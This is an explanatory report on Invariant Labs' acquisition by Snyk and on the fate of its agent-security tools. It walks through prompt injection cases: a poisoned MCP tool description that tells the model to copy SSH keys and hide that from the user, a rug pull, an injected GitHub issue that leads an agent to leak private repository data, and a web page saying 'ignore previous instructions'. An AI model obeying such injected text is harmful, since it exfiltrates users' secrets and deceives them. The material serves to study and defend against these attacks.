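# Invariant Labs after its sale to Snyk: what happened to the team, the tools and the research

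## Invariant Labs and the June 2025 sale

Invariant Labs was a Zurich company that built security tools for AI agents, which are language models that act by calling other software to do things such as read files, send email or run code. It began in 2024 as a spin-off of the university ETH Zurich. On 24 June 2025 Snyk, a Boston company that makes products for finding software vulnerabilities, announced that it had bought Invariant. The purchase gave Snyk a small research team, four tools and the credit for two findings about how attackers can make an agent act against its user.

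### Agents, MCP and prompt injection

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a set of inputs. The model receives this list with the user's request and writes a call to a tool when one would help. The surrounding program runs the call and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step.

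Developers at first had to write a separate connection for every data source. In November 2024, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, which offered a single open standard instead. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a program that offers tools is an MCP server, and the application the user works in, such as the chat program Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor, is the client. In December 2025, Anthropic gave the standard to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation. At that time, the Model Context Protocol (2025) project counted 10,000 active servers and more than 97 million monthly downloads of its developer kits.

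The weakness is that a model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the contents of any web page or email in one stream, with nothing that reliably separates instructions from material to work on. Anyone who can place text where an agent will read it can therefore try to give the agent instructions, an attack called prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison compares it to the "confused deputy" of older security writing, a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate powers on the outsider's behalf.

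### Tool poisoning and the rug pull

In Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification*, dated 1 April 2025, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer described a prompt injection attack that puts malicious instructions in a tool's description, rather than in a document, where most people expect them. They named the technique tool poisoning.

Their example was a tool called `add`, which takes two numbers and returns the sum. It also takes a text input called `sidenote`, which addition doesn't need. The tool's description opens with a line about adding numbers. Below that, a block marked as important tells the model to read Cursor's MCP settings file and copy the contents into `sidenote`, and warns that the tool will fail otherwise. It tells the model to do the same with the user's private SSH key, a file that works like a password for logging in to other machines. The last instruction is to talk about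 the mathematics and not mention the files.

When a user who has connected this server asks Cursor for a sum, Cursor passes the whole description to the model, which reads both files and calls `add` with the two numbers and the copied text. Cursor asks the user to approve the call, but in Invariant's test the dialog showed a simplified view of the inputs that hid the key. If the user approves, the attacker's server receives the key and returns the correct sum. The settings file is also valuable to the attacker because it often holds the credentials for the user's other MCP servers.

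The tool's code only adds two numbers. The attack consists of English sentences, so a scanner that looks only for malicious code would have little to flag. In a second experiment, the poisoned tool did not have to run. Its description claimed that a trusted email tool on a different server must send every message to the attacker's address, and the agent complied even though the user had named another recipient.

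Beurer-Kellner (2025), in a post on a personal site, described an attack that works even when the user does nothing careless. Somebody publishes a useful tool, people adopt it, and weeks later the publisher adds hidden instructions to its description. Clients fetch descriptions from the server, so the model gets the new text while the user, who has already approved the tool, sees no change. Invariant called this a rug pull and compared it to a known problem with software packages, where a harmless package turns malicious in a later version. It suggested pinning, in which the client stores a fingerprint of the description when the user approves the tool and checks it again before each use. Pinning catches later changes but doesn't protect users if the description contained hidden instructions from the start.

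Invariant ran these demonstrations on servers it had set up itself, and they showed that the attack worked, not that criminals were using it. Invariant also had something to sell, and its notification recommended "the Invariant stack" among the remedies. Still, the underlying problem has persisted. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes the largest revision of the protocol since its launch, and the security changes it lists concern login and authorisation rather than the text that tools feed to a model.

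### The company before the sale

Fischer (2024) announced in *ETH Spin-Off* on 12 August 2024 that Invariant was officially a university spin-off. Invariant Labs lists an earlier post, from July 2024, on a system that puts hard constraints on agents, and an August contest in which the public tried to trick an agent into revealing a password. The team also favored hard constraints in its other work. At ETH, its members had built LMQL, a query language that lets a programmer restrict what a model may write, and in the post on tool poisoning, Beurer-Kellner argued for fixed rules over trusting a model to interpret instructions correctly.

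Fischer was chief executive and Beurer-Kellner chief technology officer. Snyk's press release lists two ETH computer science professors, Martin Vechev and Florian Tramèr, alongside them as leaders of Invariant Labs. The company's own team page lists both professors as advisors, along with five other staff, one of them an intern. The difference affects what Snyk acquired, because a professor who advises a start-up can keep their university post after it is sold.

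The company's best-known work among researchers was probably AgentDojo, a test environment it built with ETH Zurich. *AgentDojo* (2024) contains 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. Each test pairs a legitimate request, say in a simulated bank or office, with an injected instruction that has a different aim. The software checks whether the agent did its job and whether the attack succeeded. AgentDojo won the $50,000 first prize in SafeBench, a contest for safety benchmarks, as Fischer and Beurer-Kellner reported in Invariant Labs' *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025). Researchers still rely on it. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for example, uses AgentDojo for its main comparison of 13 models from six providers.

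The Invariant Labs finding that drew the most attention outside research came a month before the sale. GitHub, where developers store code in public or private repositories, offers its own MCP server. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Beurer-Kellner filed an issue, a public bug report, on a public repository that held a Pac-Man game. The issue contained an injection. From the test account that owned the repository, they then asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the issue, went through the account's private repositories and, in a proposed change to the public one, published the names of private projects, a plan to move to South America, and a salary. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default, so the attack works only if the user has switched that off or approves calls without reading them.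 Milanta and Beurer-Kellner said that many users do switch it off.

The harm came from a combination of components that each worked as designed, with no poisoned tool among them. Invariant called this a toxic flow. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* divides it into private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Invariant stressed that GitHub's server code had no flaw and that GitHub could not solve the problem alone with a patch, and heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* reports the same. In August 2025 GitHub (2025) added a partial safeguard that scans for credentials in tool calls involving public repositories. The demonstration leaked a salary, which is not a credential, so the scan would presumably not stop that leak.

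By June 2025 Invariant offered four tools:

- **MCP-Scan** checks the MCP servers installed on a machine for poisoned descriptions and rug pulls.
- **Guardrails** lets a developer write rules about what an agent may do and blocks actions that break them.
- **Gateway** sits between an agent and its model provider, records the traffic and applies Guardrails rules to it.
- **Explorer** displays the recorded steps of an agent so that a person can inspect them; Invariant released its code as open source in December 2024.

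### The deal

Snyk Ltd. bought Invariant Labs AG, according to Fallegger (2025), a lawyer at VISCHER, the Swiss firm that advised Snyk. SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025) reports that the price was undisclosed and describes the deal as "not solely a talent acquisition", meaning that Snyk also wanted the technology. Knowles (2025), in *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to boost AI-native app security*, counted it as Snyk's twelfth acquisition.

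On 28 May, four weeks before the purchase, Snyk (2025) launched the AI Trust Platform, a set of products for securing software written with AI or built around it. It also launched Snyk Labs, a research arm whose first projects were an inventory of the AI models in a customer's software and a register of their risks. CRN's *Snyk Strengthens Its Hand Against Emerging AI Threats With Acquisition* incorrectly says Snyk used the purchase to establish Snyk Labs, which already existed. The May launch also included Snyk Guard, which enforces policies through "guardrails". Since Snyk announced it before the purchase, the shared word is no evidence that Invariant's Guardrails went into it.

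In its press release of 24 June, Snyk (2025) gave two main reasons for buying Invariant. Customers would get protection for ordinary applications and for agents from one supplier, and Snyk Labs would gain researchers who had found and named attacks such as tool poisoning. In a longer post on the Snyk Labs site the same day, Snyk (2025) added the commercial argument that businesses feel pressure to adopt agents but security worries hold them back. The post is less reliable on Invariant's own research. It describes the GitHub finding as weaknesses in the server that could be used to "execute malicious code", but Milanta and Beurer-Kellner had demonstrated a leak of private data and had explicitly said that the server's code was not at fault.

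The post also pointed to a precedent. Snyk's code-analysis product, Snyk Code, grew out of DeepCode, another ETH Zurich spin-off. The ETH Zurich SRI Lab lists both DeepCode and Invariant Labs among the companies its members co-founded. Snyk announced the DeepCode agreement in September 2020, and the deal closed on 5 November, according to VISCHER (2021). INSAIT, a research institute in Bulgaria, puts Snyk Code's recurring revenue at more than $100 million a year. DeepCode's chief executive, Boris Paskalev, became a director of product at Snyk and later left to co-found another start-up, LogicStar AI.

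The DeepCode precedent is a limited guide to Invariant's future. Snyk's *Accelerating our developer-first vision with DeepCode* (2020) gave a definite use for DeepCode's engine, which was to check the code that customers wrote themselves. Until then, Snyk's platform had covered open-source components, containers and infrastructure settings. Snyk gave no comparably definite plan for Invariant's tools in 2025.

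### What Snyk promised and what it left open

Taken together, the press release and the Snyk Labs post contain these commitments:

- Snyk would treat the purchase as an integration into the AI Trust Platform. Its chief executive, Peter McKay, put the benefit in the present tense: Snyk "can now offer customers a single platform" for application and agent vulnerabilities.
- The Invariant team would strengthen research at Snyk Labs.
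- The team and its methods, Guardrails among them, would improve Snyk's ability to defend agents in real time, while they run.
- Invariant would supply expertise in the near term and, in the longer term, technical solutions that fit into Snyk's platform.
- Snyk would share more "soon" with customers about research and technical developments, starting with a webinar.

None of these has a date beyond "soon", and most would be easy to meet. The closest thing to a product plan is an aside in the Snyk Labs post, which calls the code-analysis feature of Guardrails "a natural place for Snyk Code integration". The post closes by inviting engineers to learn how Guardrails, Explorer and MCP-Scan could help them, but the invitation omits Gateway, which the post describes at some length.

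Snyk made no commitment about the open-source projects. Neither announcement mentions that Invariant had published code under open licences, so users could not learn from them whether the repositories would stay public, whether new versions would carry the same licence, who would fix bugs, or whether the tools would keep their names. Snyk also did not address the future of the online services that some of the tools relied on. An open-source licence lets anyone keep using and adapting the versions already released, but it does not oblige the new owner to maintain them or publish new ones.

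Snyk said almost as little about the people. It welcomed "Marc, Luca and the team" without saying who had agreed to join, in what role or for how long. Fischer said in the press release that the team was excited to join. Neither announcement indicates whether Vechev and Tramèr would be involved with Snyk.

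## MCP-Scan becomes Snyk Agent Scan

Snyk kept developing MCP-Scan after the purchase. In early 2026 it renamed the scanner Agent Scan, moved the code to its own GitHub account and extended it to scan agent skills as well as MCP servers. Agent skills are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. In the same period Snyk removed the scanner's ability to monitor an agent while it runs and began requiring users to have a Snyk account.

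### The renaming

Invariant launched MCP-Scan on 11 April 2025, about ten weeks before the sale, and the project kept its name and address for months afterwards. Ecosyste.ms, a service that records data about open-source projects, still listed it at invariantlabs-ai/mcp-scan on 20 January 2026. Ecosyste.ms created an entry for the new address, snyk/agent-scan, on 16 February, so the project moved between those dates. Both entries have the same repository number and April 2025 creation date, so Snyk transferred the original project, with its history and followers, rather than starting a copy.

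The old name lasted a little longer on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, where users mostly get the scanner. Version 0.4, which added skill scanning, was released as mcp-scan, as PyPI's *mcp-scan* page for that release shows. Snyk's February 2026 report on agent skills also calls the tool MCP-Scan. Snyk's later documentation calls the same release "Agent Scan 0.4". The first package named snyk-agent-scan was version 0.0.1.

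The old package name still works. The newest mcp-scan on PyPI, version 0.4.3, is 2.1 kB, down from 90.6 kB in version 0.4.2, and has no description. According to Rubinlake's *Agent Scan*, it is a redirect that installs snyk-agent-scan and passes the old command on to it. Anyone who follows Invariant's instructions from 2025 now gets Snyk's scanner, under Snyk's terms of use.

### What happens during a scan

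The user starts a scan with one command. According to the README (the introductory page of Snyk's GitHub repository) as it stood on 30 May 2026, Agent Scan first checks where 13 known agents keep their settings. The agents include Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. The settings files list the MCP servers each agent uses, and the scanner also picks up any skills it finds.

Agent Scan then asks for the user's consent, because scanning a server can mean running its code. Many MCP servers are programs on the user's own machine, and the settings file holds the command that starts each one. The scanner has to start such a server to read its tool descriptions, and a malicious server could do damage then, before the scanner has examined anything. Agent Scan shows the server's name, the command and the environment variables (values passed to the program, shown blacked out) and waits for a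 yes or no. It never starts a server that the user declines.

Snyk recommends scanning untrusted servers inside a sandbox, such as a disposable virtual machine. In an automated pipeline, nobody can answer the confirmation prompt, so the operator must set the `--dangerously-run-mcp-servers` option, which starts all the servers without asking.

Invariant's version also connected to every server it found, so the danger has existed since the tool's beginning. Snyk added the consent step, which is in its description of version 0.5.0, released in spring 2026, but not in its description of version 0.4.16.

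Once a server is running, the scanner retrieves its tool descriptions, much as an agent would, along with any prompts (ready-made texts) and resources (data) the server offers. It runs some checks on the user's machine and others on Snyk's servers, to which it sends the tool names and descriptions, the skills, and the names of the agent applications. It then prints a report or produces one in a format other programs can read. Snyk says the scanner does not store or log the contents and results of tool calls.

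According to the April 2026 README on GitHub, the scanner detected more than 15 kinds of risk. The examples for MCP servers were prompt injection, tool poisoning, toxic flows and tool shadowing, in which one tool's description changes how the agent uses a trusted tool from another server. Those for skills included malware, passwords written into the text, careless handling of credentials, and exposure to content from strangers. Snyk had still listed rug pulls for the first snyk-agent-scan package, but they were not among the README's examples. The check may well still exist, since the README did not give a full list.

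### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant's GitHub demonstration showed that an agent can be unsafe even when every tool description on the machine is accurate. Toxic flow analysis is meant to catch such cases.

Suppose an agent has one tool that fetches any web page and another that reads the user's documents. With only the web tool, the agent could read an attacker's instructions on a page, but it would have no private files to leak. With only the document tool, it could read private files but couldn't send them out, and an outsider couldn't give it instructions as long as the user wrote the files. With both tools, an attacker can use a web page to instruct the agent to open the payroll file and then fetch an address on the attacker's server that contains the salaries. The attacker can then read the salaries in the server's log.

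A scanner can find this combination before any attack by reading the tools' descriptions. Early versions of Agent Scan showed the top three tools that could take part in a toxic flow, with an option to list them all. A finding means only that an attack is possible. Coding agents usually have web and file access, so many useful set-ups will presumably trigger the warning, and the obvious remedy is to remove a tool the user wanted.

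Invariant's launch announcement for MCP-Scan did not list toxic flows among the threats the tool detected. The README listed them by November 2025, when the tool still had Invariant's name.

### Which changes came from Snyk

The table compares the tool at three dates, using Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) for April 2025, the README in Invariant Labs' *mcp-scan* as it stood on 4 November 2025, and Snyk's README of 30 May 2026. The middle date falls after the sale but before the renaming. Comparing only April 2025 with May 2026 would credit Snyk with too much, since some changes came, or may have come, earlier.

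| | April 2025 (launch) | November 2025 (old name, Snyk as owner) | May 2026 (Agent Scan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account or token | None | None | Snyk account and token |
| Data sent for analysis | Tool names and descriptions | Tool names and descriptions | Tool names and descriptions, skills, names of agent applications |
| Recipient | Invariant | Invariant | Snyk |
| Outside contributions of code | Welcome | Closed | Closed |
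| Licence | Apache-2.0 | Apache-2.0 | Apache-2.0 |
| Agents covered | No list given | Claude, Cursor, Windsurf and others with settings files | 13 named agents |
| Commands | scan, inspect | scan, proxy, inspect, whitelist, help | scan, inspect, help |

Snyk clearly introduced the token requirement. The first snyk-agent-scan package did not need a token, but by version 0.4.5 Snyk was telling users to sign up and get one before running any scan. The same instruction was on GitHub by 7 April 2026.

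Invariant designed MCP-Scan from the start to send data to the vendor. At launch, it said that it collected tool descriptions, and records of how they changed, for security research, and it advised people who did not want to share them not to use the tool. Snyk added skills to the data sent, and these can reveal more about a company. A tool description is usually a few lines about a program, often a public one, whereas a skill that a company has written for its own staff can set out internal procedures in detail.

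In November 2025 the scanner also attached a persistent anonymous ID to each user's scans, with an option to leave it out. Snyk kept both the ID and the option through version 0.5.0, but neither appears in the README of 30 May 2026. Users have not necessarily gained privacy, because a token, unlike the anonymous ID, belongs to a Snyk account.

It is harder to tell whether Invariant or Snyk closed the project to outside programmers, because the sale happened between the two known dates. Invariant invited contributions in April 2025. By 4 November the README said that MCP-Scan could "currently no longer accept external contributions" because the team was concentrating on stable releases. Snyk has since kept the rule but removed the explanation, though people can still report bugs and request features. In August 2026 Ecosyste.ms recorded a CONTRIBUTING.md file in the repository, which its earlier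 entries lacked. Such files normally set out rules for outside contributors, but they can also explain that a project accepts no contributions.

The longer list of agents is an improvement, but version 0.4.16 did not fully cover every agent on it. The scanner had no location to search for OpenCode on any operating system, so it did not cover that agent at all. For OpenClaw, it could find skills but not MCP servers.

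### The end of the live proxy

MCP-Scan once had two modes, according to Invariant Labs' documentation: a scan that users ran on demand, and a proxy that monitored all MCP traffic on the machine. Invariant's launch announcement covers only the scan, so the proxy probably came later in 2025.

When a user started the proxy, MCP-Scan inserted a local copy of Gateway into the settings of each MCP server. Every tool call and result then passed through Gateway, which could log it, check it against Guardrails rules and block it if, for example, it contained a password. When the user stopped the proxy, MCP-Scan restored the settings. Everything ran on the user's machine without calls to an outside service.

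The proxy disappeared in two steps. In November 2025 it was an ordinary command, but by 20 January 2026 users had to install an extra component to run it. PyPI's page for mcp-scan 0.4.2, the last full release under the old name, still documents the proxy. The command is missing from the first snyk-agent-scan package, and the main installation file shrank from 90.6 to 64.8 kB, which suggests that Snyk removed the code as well as the documentation. Snyk therefore dropped the proxy when it switched packages, between 20 January and 7 April 2026, by which time the command was also gone from the GitHub README.

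The `whitelist` command, which let users mark individual tools as approved, was removed at the same time. The *snyk-agent-scan* page on Homebrew, a package manager for macOS and Linux, still uses the old slogan, describing a tool to "constrain, log and scan" MCP connections, although the tool now only scans them.

Free users of Agent Scan now have no part of the tool that works during an attack. The loss is significant because a scan and a proxy catch different attacks. In Invariant's GitHub demonstration, the malicious text was in a bug report that the agent received as the result of a tool call. A scan reads tool descriptions, so it could warn that the agent's tools allow a toxic flow, but it would never read the bug report. A proxy inspects both the report and the agent's next call, and with a suitable rule it can stop that call.

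Snyk said in June 2025 that Invariant's methods would improve its real-time defence of agents. The documentation for Evo, Snyk's commercial product line, now covers "Agent Behavior Governance" as well as "Agent Supply Chain Security", and the software that customers install has separate scan and guard parts. Someone who wants the old free proxy would have to specify version 0.4.2 or earlier when installing mcp-scan. The proxy should still run, since it did not depend on Invariant's servers, but it would presumably get no security fixes.

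### Open code and a hosted service

The April 2025 package and the August 2026 repository both carry the Apache-2.0 licence. It allows anyone to use, change and redistribute the code, including in commercial products, as long as they keep the licence text and copyright notices. It also grants rights to any patents the contributors hold on their contributions.

The licence covers the program on the user's machine, which finds the settings files, starts the servers, reads the descriptions and runs the local checks. It gives no right to use Snyk's analysis service, which has separate terms and requires a token. Snyk reserves the right to block accounts and treats large-scale scanning through the standard service as abuse.

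Gearscope's *Snyk Agent Scan* (2026) shows which features work without the service. In a test without a token on 22 May 2026, Gearscope could list the installed agents and skills and use the `inspect` command, which prints tool descriptions without evaluating them, but it could not run the security analysis. The test therefore could not have established Gearscope's conclusion that the scanner "immediately starts finding real vulnerabilities".

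A programmer who wanted independence from Snyk could copy the code and use an existing option to point it at a different analysis server, but would then have to build the analysis, which is most of the scanner's value. Invariant's version had the same weakness, since it sent descriptions to Invariant's Guardrails service. The practical change is that Snyk now decides who may use the service, which used to be open to anyone.

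### Background scans and skills.sh

Invariant stressed at launch that MCP-Scan read a user's settings only when the user ran it. Agent Scan also has a mode that scans a machine at regular intervals and reports to the company's Evo account. Snyk sets this up on request and mentions doing so through device-management software, which employers use to manage staff computers, or through the security product CrowdStrike. A security team can then see in one place which agents, servers and skills employees have installed.

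Background mode is useful to a company because an employee can connect an agent to a new server in a minute without telling anybody. It also means the scanner serves the employer instead of the user, since the employer now decides when to scan and reads the results. Snyk describes the consent prompt as a feature of interactive scans, and its README does not specify how background scans treat local servers that need to be started.

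Snyk has also added the scanner to its established command-line program, which developers use to check code for vulnerabilities. Snyk announced in an update to the program that "MCP Scan is now part of the Snyk CLI". This and the link to Evo are evidence that Snyk carried out the integration it had promised for at least one of Invariant's tools.

The best-known outside use is less certain. Snyk has said that skills.sh, a directory of agent skills run by the web company Vercel, uses its scanning. Rubinlake repeats the claim but does not independently confirm it, so confirmation from Vercel would be better evidence. If the claim is right, skills.sh probably does not use the public version of the service, because Snyk asks anyone who wants to include scan results in a registry to get in touch and provides separate interfaces for them.

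### Adoption

The longest run of figures is for GitHub stars, which users give to a project by clicking a button. About two weeks after the first release, Ecosyste.ms' *mcp-scan* page showed 176. The later Ecosyste.ms records give these totals:

| Date | Stars | Forks (copies made by other users) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 176 | 11 |
| 20 January 2026 | 1,404 | 138 |
| 7 April 2026 | 2,069 | 197 |
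| 26 August 2026 | 2,958 | 260 |

More than half of the stars date from after 20 January 2026. The project gained fewer than five a day over the nine months before that, about nine a day between January and April, and then about six a day until late August. The faster growth coincided with skill scanning, the new name and the move to a much better-known company's account, and the totals are not enough to tell which of these attracted people.

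Stars are also a poor measure of use. Starring a project takes one click, and people often do it to bookmark the page, so a star does not show that someone installed the scanner or still runs it. The 2026 totals include everyone who starred the project when it belonged to Invariant.

Homebrew's installation count is much lower and a closer measure of actual use, with 1,255 installations in a year and 193 in the latest 30 days, as of summer 2026. It certainly undercounts users, because Snyk's instructions point people to the PyPI package, and it would miss company machines that run the scanner through Evo.

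The development record is firmer evidence that Snyk has kept maintaining the tool. Programmers had made 595 changes to the code by late August 2026, including 426 in the previous twelve months, all after the sale. Version 0.6.0 came out that month.

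## Guardrails, Gateway and Explorer

The live proxy that Snyk removed from the scanner relied on Gateway and Guardrails. Invariant also offered those two tools separately from the scanner, together with Explorer, as a system for monitoring and restricting agents. Their package pages and documentation have no closure notice, but none of the three has a recorded change after January 2026. Snyk has built similar functions into Evo, its commercial product line.

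### How the three worked together

An agent normally sends its requests straight to a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. To add Gateway, a developer changes the web address the agent sends them to. Gateway then forwards each request to the provider and returns the reply, as Invariant Labs' *Invariant Gateway* explains. Gateway can also sit between an agent and its MCP servers.

A model does not retain earlier requests, so the agent usually sends the whole conversation each time, including past tool calls and their results. Gateway therefore receives the full sequence of steps, called a trace, and Guardrails checks it against the developer's rules before and after each request. If the trace breaks a rule, the agent receives an error. Invariant Labs' *Invariant Agent Security* gives the example of a rule against mentioning the film *Fight Club*. When a user asks about the film, the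 agent gets a "BadRequest" error that quotes the rule.

Gateway also sends the trace to Explorer, where a developer can go through it step by step, add notes and share it with colleagues, according to Invariant Labs. Developers who used Gateway with MCP servers also had to enter their rules in Explorer rather than in their own code.

### A rule about web pages and email

A Guardrails rule starts with the word `raise` and a message, followed by conditions that must all be true. Invariant Labs' *Invariant Guardrails* gives an example for an agent that can read web pages and send email:

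| Line of the rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `raise "Don't use send_email after get_website" if:` | Report this message if every condition below is true |
| `(output: ToolOutput) -> (call2: ToolCall)` | A tool result came before a tool call and could have influenced it |
| `output is tool:get_website` | The result is a web page |
| `prompt_injection(output.content, threshold=0.7)` | A detector scores the page as a likely prompt injection, with 0.7 as the threshold |
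| `call2 is tool:send_email` | The later call sends an email |

The message makes the rule sound stricter than it is. The rule applies only when the detector flags a page, so the agent may still send email after reading an ordinary page.

In the example trace, a user asks the agent to check a web address, and the model calls `get_website`. The page contains instructions to ignore previous instructions and send an email with the subject "Hacked!". The model then calls `send_email` with that subject. Guardrails matches the page to the first half of the rule and the email to the second, and returns one error with the rule's message.

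The trace ends after the model has asked to send the email but before any program has sent it. Gateway checks the model's reply at this point, so it can block the email.

### What the rules catch and miss

A filter that checks one message at a time might also have caught that attack, since the page contained an obvious injection. Rules over a sequence are more useful when each message looks harmless. Invariant Labs' launch post for Guardrails included a rule that stops an agent from emailing an outside address after it has opened the user's inbox. Reading the inbox and emailing an outsider are both normal, so a single-message filter has no good reason to block either. The rule blocks only the combination. It doesn't depend on recognising the attacker's text, so rewording that text doesn't help the attacker. Snyk's *Securing the MCP Servers Ecosystem* similarly argues that real attacks chain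 legitimate tools and that prompt filters alone will not stop them.

But the inbox rule also stops the agent from answering a client's message when the user has read it and wants a reply sent. The arrow in a rule means that data from the first step *can* reach the second, according to *Invariant Security Analyzer*, Invariant Labs' 2024 introduction to the language. Guardrails cannot tell whether the data did influence the call. Adding a detector, as in the web page example, reduces false alarms but lets attackers try to write text that scores below the threshold.

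Invariant's own inbox rule contains a mistake. It uses the pattern `.*@[^ourcompany.com$].*` to identify outside addresses. In regular expressions, square brackets stand for one character, so the pattern tests only the first character after the @ sign. It catches an address at gmail.com but misses outlook.com, yahoo.com and every other domain that starts with a letter in "ourcompany". The faulty rule appears in both the launch post and the package description. The launch post also has a rule on leaks of personal data, which uses a pattern that works.

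Even a correct rule covers only the tools it names. In Invariant's GitHub demonstration, private data leaked through a proposed code change, which a rule about `send_email` would not have stopped. Gateway also cannot control actions that bypass it, such as calls to an MCP server that the developer never connected to Gateway.

### The state of each project

Guardrails was still under the invariantlabs-ai GitHub account in May 2026, about three months after Snyk moved the scanner to its own account. The table gives the latest known state of each project.

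| | Guardrails | Gateway | Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest package on PyPI | invariant-ai 0.3.5 | invariant-gateway 0.0.9 | Started through invariant-ai |
| Last recorded activity in the repository | 12 January 2026 | 17 July 2025 | 20 October 2025 |
| When that record was made | May 2026 | About November 2025 | About November 2025 |
| Archived in about November 2025 | No | No | No |
| GitHub stars at the latest record | 410 | 52 | 40 |

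The Gateway and Explorer dates come from a copy of Invariant Labs' GitHub account page, so either project may have changed since. The January date for Guardrails comes from MeshKore's *invariant* (2026), a directory entry based on GitHub data. SourcePulse's *invariant*, from a service that tracks repositories, labels the project's responsiveness "inactive" and counts one new issue and no proposed code changes in 30 days. That label is based on repository activity, not an announcement by Snyk. Owners can close a GitHub project by archiving it, which makes it read-only, but Snyk had not archived any of the three by about November 2025.

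Gateway had at least one release after the sale. Socket's package listing for *invariant-gateway* from around the start of August 2025 shows 0.0.8 as the newest version, so 0.0.9 came later. The November record shows the repository's last change in July, so 0.0.9 either packaged existing work or came out after that record.

The package pages give users little guidance. The Guardrails page still describes the tool as an open-source project by Invariant Labs and does not mention Snyk. It also says contributions are welcome, although the scanner project no longer accepts outside code.

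It is less clear whether the hosted service still works. Invariant's documentation still has instructions for new users to create an Explorer account and an API key, and lists no closing date. This is weak evidence that the service works, since companies often leave instructions online after switching a service off. Anyone who plans to depend on it can first test it by creating a key and sending a request.

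### What users can run on their own

All three projects have the same Apache-2.0 licence as the scanner. Guardrails is the easiest to run independently. Its `LocalPolicy` class checks a trace entirely on the user's machine and needs no account, while the similarly named `Policy` class sends the trace to Invariant's service and requires a key.

Explorer also runs on the user's own machine. Ecosyste.ms' *Invariant Explorer* reproduces the instructions, which use Docker Compose, a program for starting packaged software, and store the data in a local folder.

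Gateway needs more care because, although a company can run its own copy, the published version sends traces to Invariant's public Explorer server by default. Those traces can contain anything the agent has read, including customer records and passwords. The operator has to change the `INVARIANT_API_URL` setting to send them to a local Explorer. For MCP traffic, Gateway uses the Invariant key to check rules as well as to store traces, so the operator should also find out where the rule checks take place.

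A developer can avoid Gateway by calling `LocalPolicy` from the agent's own code, after the model proposes a tool call and before the program runs it. Invariant's 2024 introduction describes the same arrangement with an earlier class called `Monitor`.

Gateway will probably become outdated sooner than Guardrails. It has to handle the formats that model providers and MCP servers use, and MCP had its largest revision in 2026, a year after Gateway's last recorded change. Guardrails only needs a list of messages in a fixed format, which a developer can produce from almost any agent. Its injection detector may become less effective, though, because attackers can adapt to a detector that nobody updates.

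### From Evo to Agentic Development Security

Snyk launched Evo in an experimental preview on 22 October 2025. In the announcement, Snyk (2025) described a group of AI agents for security work, two of which overlapped with Invariant's tools. The MCP Scan Agent would find MCP servers on developers' machines and enforce "real-time guardrails", and the Policy Agent would let security staff write policies in ordinary language.

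A closer match came that December, when Huszcza (2025) announced Evo Agent Guard for Cursor in *From Code to Agents*. It uses hooks, which are points where Cursor runs an outside program before continuing. Agent Guard checks prompts, shell commands, tool calls and tool results with fixed rules and machine-learning detectors. It can block an action or remove the dangerous part, and it reconstructs the agent's full trace to find toxic flows. Snyk's *Evo Agent Guard* also describes a feed of agent activity that security staff can filter by machine or session.

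Agent Guard combined the main functions of Gateway, Guardrails and Explorer, but for a narrower set of agents. Invariant's tools worked with agents that developers built themselves and with some ready-made ones. The preview of Agent Guard supported only Cursor and Claude Code, so a company that had written its own customer-service agent could use Guardrails but not Agent Guard. In March 2026, Snyk (2026) still listed Agent Guard as a private preview.

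On 23 June 2026, Snyk (2026) announced Evo Agentic Development Security (ADS), with general availability from 29 June. Snyk's *Agentic Development Security (ADS)* divides the product into three parts:

- Agent Supply Chain Security covers what coding agents use. It finds and assesses MCP servers, skills and other tools.
- Agent Behavior Governance covers what agents do. It checks actions against company policy before they run.
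- Trusted Output Assurance covers what agents generate. It scans new code for vulnerabilities as the agent writes it.

The press release implied that all three would soon be generally available. Snyk's *Announcing Agentic Development Security (ADS)* (2026), published the same day, said behavior governance was in open preview.

Snyk's current documentation also describes less than the announcement did. Snyk's *Agent Behavior Governance* states that the product considers the whole session, including the order of actions, but lists only one supported use, MCP Governance. According to Snyk's *Secure how software is built in the age of AI agents*, this feature finds the MCP servers that agents use and enforces the customer's list of approved ones. Blocking unapproved servers would not have stopped Invariant's GitHub attack if the customer had approved GitHub's official server, as many presumably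 would.

Customers also have no obvious way to write an equivalent of Invariant's email rule. According to Snyk's *Policies & issues*, a policy in Evo has up to 12 conditions, each about an attribute of an asset. This format suits a requirement such as "only approved servers", but it has no evident way to express an order of events, such as a suspicious web page followed by an email. Snyk may check for some sequences with built-in detectors, since its Agent Guard page lists toxic flows among the risks covered.

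Hooks depend on the agent that runs them. ADS supports behavior governance for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and allows up to 5,000 checks per machine per day. In the default installation, Codex prompts the developer to allow the hooks, and if the developer refuses, Snyk does not govern Codex on that machine. Snyk's *Activation and deployment* recommends a managed installation, which requires administrator rights but avoids the prompt.

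Snyk continued to release updates in autumn 2026. Snyk's *Product Updates* lists signed installers for macOS and Windows and an Evo MCP Server that lets an agent look up a company's AI assets and create or change its security policies. An agent that also reads untrusted text could be tricked into weakening the policies meant to restrain it, unless the company limits what the agent may change.

### Snyk's figures on MCP use

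Snyk supported the ADS launch with anonymized data from nearly 9,700 developer environments. According to the blog post, 50.8% had MCP connections, and the sample included 4,524 different servers. One in 12 developers with MCP servers had a finding that Snyk rated high or critical. If each environment belongs to one developer, that is about 410 people, or roughly 4% of the whole sample.

The data came from Snyk's own scans, so the sample covers only people whose machines ran its software, and they may not represent developers in general. Snyk also decided what counted as high or critical, and it sells the remedy. SiliconANGLE (2026) attributed the data to Snyk, so its report is not independent confirmation.

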